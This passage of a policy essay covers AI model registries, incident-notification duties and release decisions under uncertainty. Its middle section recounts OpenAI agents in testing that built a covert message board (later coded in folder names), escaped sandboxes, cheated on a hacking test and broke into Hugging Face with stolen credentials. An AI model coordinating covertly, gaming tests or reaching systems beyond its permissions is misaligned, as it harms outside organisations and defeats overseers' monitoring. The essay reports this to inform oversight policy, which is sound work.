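Developers who don't file their models risk enforcement. In April 2026 China's internet regulator began a campaign against AI abuses and put unfiled models first among its targets, as HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* reported. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* says the authorities removed them all. The figure covers every kind of violation, including poisoned data and missing labels, and neither outlet reports what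 share lacked a filing. Huawei now checks filings before it admits an AI service to its app store. This is close to the duty that the American proposals place on buyers, except that the app store does the checking.

The Chinese trigger is poorly suited to frontier capabilities because it depends on whether a service reaches the public and could influence opinion. The developer of a modest public chatbot has to file, while the developer of a model used only in-house does not, even if that model is very good at breaking into computers. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, sees the same institutional pattern in American testing agreements, even though the two governments look for different things. He wants Congress to define the models and risks that American reviews cover and to set time limits. He warns that a safety review can otherwise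 drift into licensing, and China's system shows that this takes little change.

### Europe and New York

Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their confidential registry with the draft EU AI Act of 2023, which would have required developers of large general models to enter details in a public database. The final Act limits the database to high-risk systems, which it defines by their use, such as in hiring, education or border control. A firm that sells a hiring tool built on Heron must enter its name and contact details, the tool's purpose and the countries where it is offered, but it does not register Heron itself. The public can read most entries, but entries for policing and migration systems go into a closed section. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a contact directory. It has also been delayed, because EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, before they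 began to apply.

Heron would belong on another list, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to publish this list and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. A model is added after its provider notifies the Commission or the Commission designates it, so being listed does not grant permission. The list would mainly inform companies building on Heron that its provider is subject to the stricter duties. The Act sets no date for the first edition, and the Commission does not appear to have published one in the months after those duties began in August 2025.

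New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to register, rather than individual models to be registered. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York with California and Illinois, and all three states' frontier laws rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. With a register of companies, the state doesn't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, but it can't see which models a company has unless another rule requires the company to report them.

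### Registering the people who test

Registry entries often rest on test results, so someone has to judge whether the tests were sound. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California also needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment. Illinois's SB 315 introduces an audit requirement for frontier developers from 2028. If only a few firms can do this work by then, developers will have to wait for them or hire less capable auditors.

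California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out legally mandated audits. The agency would publish their details and give people a way to report misconduct. Enrolment would not show that an auditor is skilled.

Under the early 2025 version of SB 813, the attorney general designates private organisations that meet certain requirements, and can revoke the designation. Those organisations certify developers, and a certified developer gains a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model causes. This gives developers a reason to seek certification, though they can still launch models without it. It also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

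McKernon and colleagues argue that governments should run model registries themselves, noting that reliance on private credit ratings contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis. The issuers of the securities paid the agencies that rated them. An evaluator registry would therefore need to record each evaluator's name and methods, who pays it, and its other clients. A complaints channel would help only if somebody followed up the complaints, and outsiders who never see the test data would struggle to make any.

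### Thieves, stale entries and missing models

A single database describing every advanced model would be an obvious target. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that the locations of data centres, the names of people with access and the results of dangerous-capability tests would all help an attacker. They propose restricting access, securing the registry strongly and collecting only the information it needs. In both proposals the developer keeps the most valuable items, the weights and the training data, so a thief who broke into the registry would get a good description of Heron but not the model itself. The entry on the developer's security is a problem because it could also help an attacker. A registrar could reduce that danger by recording which standard the developer meets and who checked, and leaving the details on the developer's premises.

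Stale entries are harder to prevent. McKernon and colleagues ask developers to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, after rejecting a quarterly schedule as too burdensome and a yearly one as too slow. Between updates, a company could loosen Heron's safeguards without anyone correcting the record. China's regulator recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026, when its register already held more than 1,100 services. The regulator may count only major changes, but AI companies revise their products so often that many entries are probably out of date.

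Incumbents have less to gain from a registry than from most regulation, provided the registrar cannot refuse registration. Developers already have most of the information they need to file, and high thresholds exempt small firms. Incumbents gain more if developers must wait to be registered. A large company can withstand a two-month review of Heron more easily than a start-up with four months of cash, and cautious buyers may stay with suppliers whose registration is not in doubt. Apple still faced a long wait in China despite its size, and local partners seem to have mattered more there.

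A registry's main weakness is with open models. A cooperative developer can register Heron before uploading the weights, and a hosting site could refuse files without a registration number, but neither step covers a copy that someone has already downloaded and altered, or a developer abroad who ignores the law. Hadfield and colleagues reply that registration at least separates scrupulous developers from those who merit a closer look. That works only if the authorities can find the second group, which is not in the registry. They would have to use other sources, such as cloud companies' records of very large training runs that match no entry, but those records would not reveal a group that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few rented chips.

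## Duties to notify the government

A registry lists what developers have reported, and a notification duty sets the deadline for reporting it. Unlike an approval requirement, a notification duty does not make the developer wait for an answer. An authority that learns something alarming from a notice therefore needs some other legal power to act on it, and enough time to use that power.

How much time the government has to act depends on whether the notice comes before or during training, at release, or after an incident. Later notice gives officials better evidence but leaves them less able to prevent harm, an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

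### What the rules require

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) focused on training. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, report who held the model weights and how they were protected, and share the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

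The order required this information "on an ongoing basis", without a deadline for each report. The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly schedule in September 2024 but never finalised it. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which wilfully withholding information can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. It included no separate duty to report incidents. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

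Article 52 of the EU AI Act also requires early notice. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, normally the 10^25 threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the deadline can pass before training ends. The notice must show that the model meets the condition.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and several other developers have signed, also requires a model report at release. The report describes the model, the provider's risk assessment and safeguards, and why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines for the first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The reports go to the Commission's AI Office. Fines can reach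 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, although the Commission could not impose them before 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model. According to Brookings, the report includes the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

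SB 53's duty to report incidents applies to any developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue (California Assembly analysis). The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify "appropriate authorities" within 24 hours (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general enforces (O'Melveny).

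New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Regime | Before or during training, or in internal use | At release | After an incident |
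|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Ongoing reports, with no fixed date | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Two weeks from meeting the systemic-risk condition, or from knowing the model will meet it | Model report by market launch, or up to 15 working days later if the provider sends an interim report | Two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
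| California, SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Public transparency report before release | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Periodic summaries of internal-use risk | Public transparency report | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred |

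### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how these duties work when the harm comes from a model under test. It began in training two months earlier. OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), many of which it had cut off from the internet. It gave the agents access to an internal package server, Artifactory, so they could install software. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it, according to OpenAI's technical report. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make the server fetch internet pages for them. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity around then.

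On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package server during ExploitGym, a test in which they must exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber filters to measure what the models could do. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity brought the server down on 4 July. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, discovered the administrator-level compromise and took the server offline. It then rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

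By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, where they used folder names as messages. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gain administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, and download four private code repositories. Mission Local reports that about 700 of the 1,200 agents that had found the message board joined the attack.

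The agents were trying to pass the test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the breach. Most of the agents had already found the right string by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

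Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into OpenAI's internal systems, and on 20 July they found credentials that matched the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, played a smaller part.

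### Which deadlines would have produced a notice

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI knew on 5 July that agents had compromised its package server, and on 20 July that they had probably attacked another company. Under SB 53's 15-day limit, a report would have been due on 20 July counting from the first date, or on 4 August counting from the second. But according to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", so by the state's reading no report was due.

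Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why SB 53 probably did not require the breach to be reported. The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, at a minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets the first two conditions, but the third is difficult to show because the attack injured nobody and cost little.

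Arnold and Llerena also differ from KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* on whether the law excludes incidents during evaluations like OpenAI's. They point out that OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, and that as far as they know nobody designed it to provoke an attack on an outside company. Their reading fits the law's wording better, but it would not have settled the matter, since the question of catastrophic risk remains.

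The summaries that SB 53 requires on internal use might not have helped either. A developer has to summarise only the risk assessments it has made, so an incident alone does not trigger a summary. On a quarterly schedule, a summary covering July would have reached the state in the autumn.

If New York's RAISE Act had been in force, its reporting deadline would have fallen on 8 July or 23 July. But the act defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, so a company could have argued that it had nothing to report. If Executive Order 14110 had still been in force, officials might have learned that the research model existed, provided its training exceeded the threshold. The order also covered red-team results, so officials might have received some account of the July tests, but under the proposed quarterly schedule it would have arrived after September.

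The EU code was the rule most likely to have led to a notice. Its five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 10 July, one day before the attack on Hugging Face, if the break-in on OpenAI's own package server counts as a serious breach, and otherwise on 25 July. The EU rules ordinarily apply to models on the market, which the main model was not, so the stronger case for a duty to notify rests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller role. Article 52 would not have helped because it requires notice of models, not incidents.

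OpenAI went public one day after finding the link, before any of the deadlines counted from 20 July. According to KQED, it also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. A legal duty to notify would therefore have had little effect on the timing once OpenAI understood what had happened, though it could have mattered two weeks earlier if the law had treated the events of 5 July as reportable.

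OpenAI was slower to tell a government in another case. It learned in August 2026 of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Even if it learned on 31 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 3 September and a five-day limit on 5 September. The notice would have fallen within California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI learned of the access on 26 August or later. In any case, a report under SB 53 would have gone to California's government, and the law does not require a developer to tell the foreign government whose system was involved.

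### SB 53's first year

Little is known about whether developers comply with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The first public dispute came within weeks, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own published framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

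At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Until then, the public cannot tell whether developers have had no reportable incidents or have failed to report those they had.

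The detailed account of the Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI and two research groups it invited in, METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that the groups' review covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated. A regulator with powers of investigation could have asked about both.

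### Harm before release

The breach is strong evidence that duties tied to release can come too late. OpenAI never planned to release the main model, so a rule requiring a report at launch would never have applied to it. Arnold and Llerena expect the problem to grow as the gap between developers' internal and public models widens. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

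Earlier notice also depends on how soon the developer detects an incident. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its test environments poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. OpenAI wants California to close part of this gap by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It is judging its own system in hindsight, but the claim suggests that better monitoring could have gained more time than a shorter legal deadline.

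Reporting more incidents takes up developers' time, and a broad duty could overwhelm the regulator. OpenAI found that agents probed their restrictions increasingly often during one training run, and a law that covered every attempt might produce thousands of insignificant reports. A narrower duty could apply only when a model reaches an outside organisation's system without permission. That would have covered an episode on 26 May, when agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack, but a report in early June would still have shown the regulator that agents were reaching outside systems.

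Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden on developers by letting them send a brief notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the incident. For less urgent matters they favour periodic reports, which also give companies less reason to rush an assessment before a launch. But they want the full report to cover much more than SB 53's four items, including how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how difficult the models were to stop. They also warn against requiring reports only when a company has carried out a risk assessment, since it could then avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker assessments.

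Incident reports could also leak, and a good one may describe a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed. OpenAI privately told the maker of Artifactory about one such flaw on 6 July. A thief who stole the same details from a state office could have used them against other companies running the software. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but this does not protect them from theft. Developers could leave the technical details out of the first notice and give them only to the software's maker and to officials who can store them securely. Too much secrecy, however, could hinder outside analysis. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts with much of the early analysis of the breach, and they criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use.

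The hardest objection to answer is that the agency may be unable to act on a report. California's reports go to an office that mainly prepares for fires, floods and earthquakes. Singer and colleagues, who broadly support SB 53, say the state still has to decide how to sort incident reports. If the office had received a notice about the package server on 8 July, SB 53 would not have let it order OpenAI to stop the tests. The office would also have needed specialists to see why a crashed server mattered, given that OpenAI's own incident leaders had missed the message board. Arnold and Llerena propose that states pass such reports to federal agencies, which have more expertise in national security, and that officials have the power to warn companies at risk. On 8 July agents were already posting requests on the message board for test material stored at Hugging Face, so an official with access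 to those messages would have known to warn Hugging Face.

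## Choosing between release, delay and refusal under uncertainty

An official who is warned in time and has the power to act must still decide without knowing how dangerous the model is. Suppose the official can let Heron launch now, delay it for a test, or refuse it. People who agree on every fact about Heron may still choose differently because they follow different decision rules.

### Five rules applied to one model

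Take some invented numbers. There is a 5% chance that Heron is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous Heron does 100 units of harm, while releasing a safe one brings a benefit of 10. A test catches 80% of dangerous models but also stops 10% of safe ones, and waiting for the result cuts the benefit of a safe launch from 10 to 9. On average, the two ways of releasing Heron are worth:

Release now: (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5

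Test first, and release only after a pass: (0.95 × 0.9 × 9) − (0.05 × 0.2 × 100) ≈ 6.7

| Choice | If Heron is safe | If Heron is dangerous | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 | 100 |
| Test first (average over test results) | 8.1 | −20 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The expected-value rule weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total, which here is testing. Immediate launch would be the best option only if the chance of danger were below about 2.3%, and refusal only if it were above about 29%. Two officials who put the chance of danger at 4% and 25% could therefore both vote for the test.

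An authority that applies a fixed limit on acceptable risk considers only whether the danger is small enough, not the benefit of release. Of 1,000 models like Heron, 50 would be dangerous, and 10 of those would pass the test along with 855 safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If Heron passed, the authority would release it under a 2% limit but refuse under a 1% limit, even though release would have an expected value of about 7.7.

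Minimax regret uses no probabilities. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded if the authority had known the truth. Under this rule, the authority picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example that is refusal, whose largest possible regret is the forgone benefit of 10. If a safe Heron were worth more than 20, the authority would test instead. But it would still refuse the Heron in the table if the chance of danger were one in a million, which is hard to defend when anyone has a rough idea of the odds.

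The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This would let the authority demand a test on suggestive evidence, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or how long a delay can last. Strong precaution forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe enough. In its strictest form, only the worst outcome counts. The authority would then have to refuse Heron, because even a tested model might cause the full 100 units of harm. But refusal can also have a terrible worst case. If Heron would have found the software flaw that an attacker later uses against a hospital network, strict precaution rules out both releasing the model and withholding it.

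### If a rival releases the same danger

The calculation so far assumes that stopping Heron prevents the harm. Suppose instead that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway with probability q, and that the rival's release doesn't supply Heron's benefit. The test stops a dangerous Heron in 4% of all cases, and in a share q of those the public still suffers the harm. Testing is then worth about 6.7 − 4q. Releasing now is still worth 4.5, so testing is the better choice only if q is below about 0.55.

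This figure is quite sensitive to the assumptions. If the rival would also replace the benefit lost when the test wrongly stops a safe Heron, the break-even point rises to about 0.72. The calculation also treats two dangerous releases as no worse than one. That may be right for a published weapon recipe, but if each release helps different attackers and the harms add up, testing is worthwhile whatever the rival does.

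An authority that could restrain both developers can lower q by applying the same test to each, so a high q is a weak excuse for it. A high q does limit what the authority can do when the rival is abroad or unknown. When several developers judge independently, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

### The value of waiting

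Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why waiting can have a value of its own. Their standard example is wild land that someone could develop now or later. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state. If that may become clearer, developing the land now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value, even to a decision-maker who is not averse to risk. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

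In Heron's case, if the test could not change the decision, waiting and then releasing the model would be worth 3.55, or 0.95 less than releasing it now. The test's ability to change the decision adds about 3.1, which is the quasi-option value. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* states that, in general, delay can beat acting now only if we expect to decide better later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial.

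The choice between release and delay depends heavily on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption fits laboratory tests of Heron fairly well, but it fits problems that appear only in wide use much less well, since holding Heron back would also hold back the evidence. A limited release is a compromise, because it produces some of that evidence while the developer can still close the accounts.

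Restrictions can also be hard to undo. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies real options theory to the regulator, noting that governments rarely repeal regulations. By that reasoning, an authority should be slow to adopt a permanent ban. A three-month hold that lapses unless renewed would leave it much freer to change course.

### How fast a powerful technology should spread

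Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage is proportional to its power, and some sectors cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely:

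Chance of disaster after t quiet years = μe^(−λt) ÷ (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ)

Here μ is the initial chance that a disaster is coming, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so. In the paper's example, μ is 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. Twenty years without a disaster lower the chance to about 8%, and forty lower it to about 3%. The sectors with the least potential for damage should switch to the new technology first, and the rest should follow at an accelerating pace. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

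If it grows by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption if the new technology's damage in a disaster would exceed its output. This is because the potential damage grows with the technology's power, and the distant benefits become so large that a short delay reduces their total only slightly. Where damages are small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

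The long timetable is also partly due to the starting point. Acemoglu and Lensman's example begins with the new technology no better than the old, so early delay loses almost nothing. With their figures, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growth case, or the first nine in the faster one. A firm that would save money with Heron today, however, would lose those savings by waiting. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors adopt the technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that experiments in a few sectors could change the result. Rules that effectively prevent misuse could also change it.

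Their finding about incentives depends less on these numbers. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and sometimes in the wrong order. One remedy is to let low-damage sectors adopt when they choose while barring high-damage sectors until a set date. An authority could try this with a hosted Heron by restricting which customers may use it. Once the weights can be downloaded, the authority would have to police every sector separately.

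### Timing superintelligence

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts much more weight on the cost of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might cure most of what kills them. He considers only people already alive, and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if all goes well. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

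(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. That figure relies on counting a year of life in the distant future as fully as next year. With the 3% annual discount rate that Bostrom uses in later versions of the model, and no improvement in the quality of life, the limit drops to about 44%.

The choice between launching now and never launching is artificial, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Without discounting, the best delay in years is

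t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the initial risk, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the model says to launch at once. Take an initial risk of 20%. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile. If it cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, and at 50% a year it is about two and a half years. At 90% a year it falls back to about 15 months because the work is soon done.

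Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. He therefore recommends reaching that stage quickly and then pausing before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. When he adds safety tests to the model, the launch date depends on their results, with an early launch after repeated passes and a delay after failures. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggested that accepting risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept higher risks.

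The obvious objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. He does this deliberately, and notes that his 2003 work found that counting them could justify very long delays. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would cite the paper in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the interests of living people may be one part of a fuller view and are worth examining separately. Other readers have noticed that the simple formula treats a 97% chance of killing everyone like the certain death of 97% of people, so it would justify sacrificing most of humanity to give the rest very long lives. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, and finds that position abhorrent in present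 circumstances.

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development towards less scrupulous actors. His models are a particularly poor guide to a single launch. Holding Heron back for three months makes its customers wait three months, but it delays a cure for ageing only if it slows the research needed to find one.

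### Limits on risk and tests of capability

Expected value, fixed limits and the timing models all need a probability of harm, and in AI nobody can measure one well. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked at how other industries handle this. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation guidance says that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death for a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For risks in between, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

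Regulators do not agree on how much risk is acceptable. Depending on the industry and country, they accept a yearly chance of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in setting a limit. It applies to the harm itself, lets a regulator compare cyber risks with biological ones, and prevents a company that has committed to it beforehand from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates, which are easy to defend when there is so little data.

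They therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, because testers can check those more reliably than risk. Suppose a government decides that Heron may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. If its intelligence services estimate a 2% chance that a group will attempt one with Heron's help, Heron may raise that group's chance of success by no more than five percentage points. The capability threshold is the test result that corresponds to a five-point rise. If the chance of an attempt is 10%, the permitted rise falls to one point.

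Koessler and colleagues would not base the decision on such a calculation alone, because every step in it is uncertain. It is useful because it makes people consider likelihood. In 2024 they found that companies, which use if-then policies to tie safeguards to capabilities, seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause a disaster and much less on how likely that was. They also noted that the risk one model adds is hard to measure. If every developer counts its competitors' expected releases as part of the background risk, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others. In the Heron example, each developer would be assuming that q is high and helping to make it so.

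### What the single numbers hide

The 5% in the Heron example would be somebody's judgement, and experts can be badly wrong even about physics. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that Heron's evaluators have missed something and the true chance of danger is 50%. The average chance of danger is then 9.5%, and releasing now has a slightly negative value, while testing first is still worth about 5.4. An authority that doubts its own estimate therefore has a stronger case for testing, provided that the test doesn't rest on the same mistaken assumption.

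Shared mistakes also limit the value of adding more tests. If a second test were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, a Heron that passed both would have only about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous. But a model that can detect one test may well detect the other. If both tests miss exactly the same models, the chance stays at 1.2%, even though the authority is more confident. Even with independent errors, the two tests together would wrongly stop 19% of safe models, and the expected value would rise only from 6.70 to 6.73 if the second test added no delay.

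The totals also combine gains and losses that fall on different people. Say Heron's developer receives 40% of the benefit but bears only 10% of the harm. Releasing now is worth 3.3 to the developer and testing about 3.0, so it would rather skip the test, even though testing is better for society as a whole. Officials have the opposite bias, as in drug approval, because the public blames them more readily for a bad release than for missed benefits. Delay also harms some people. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

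When the evidence is thin, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose the law lets Heron launch unless the authority can show at least a 10% chance of danger. If the chance is 5%, Heron launches untested. If the developer must instead show that the chance is below 1%, Heron stays off the market even after passing its test. The burden also affects how much anyone learns about the dangers, because a developer must pay to look for them if it has to prove safety but has little reason to look if it may launch by default.

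There is a good case for placing the burden of proof on the developer where the harm could be severe and irreversible, since the developer has the model and the test data. Koessler and colleagues likewise favour a larger margin of safety for such harms. For mild or reversible harms, it is more reasonable to place the burden on the authority. No test can show that Heron is harmless in every possible use, and a burden that no evidence could meet amounts to a ban. A rule that puts the burden on the developer therefore has to state which results would be enough.

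## The release rules AI companies set for themselves

The leading AI companies have written rules of this kind for their own models, usually in if-then form. If a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model. Heron's developer might promise that if the model triples a novice's success rate at a weapons-related laboratory task, it will filter biology conversations and guard the weights against professional thieves before launch. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend pairing a measure of danger, such as the novice's success rate, with a measure of protection, such as the share of harmful requests that the filters stop. A company that can't reach the required protection should pause development or deployment until it can.

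Anthropic applied its own release rule in May 2025. Its testers could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so the company released the model with a stronger set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Nobody had shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, but Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the capability threshold for these safeguards and acted as if it had. This is one way to put the burden of proof on the developer.

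### Three policies

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and its thresholds include help with chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. A model crosses the research threshold if AI doubles the pace of progress from its 2018–2024 rate. Since February 2026 the policy has relied heavily on a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's safety goals, and public Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026).

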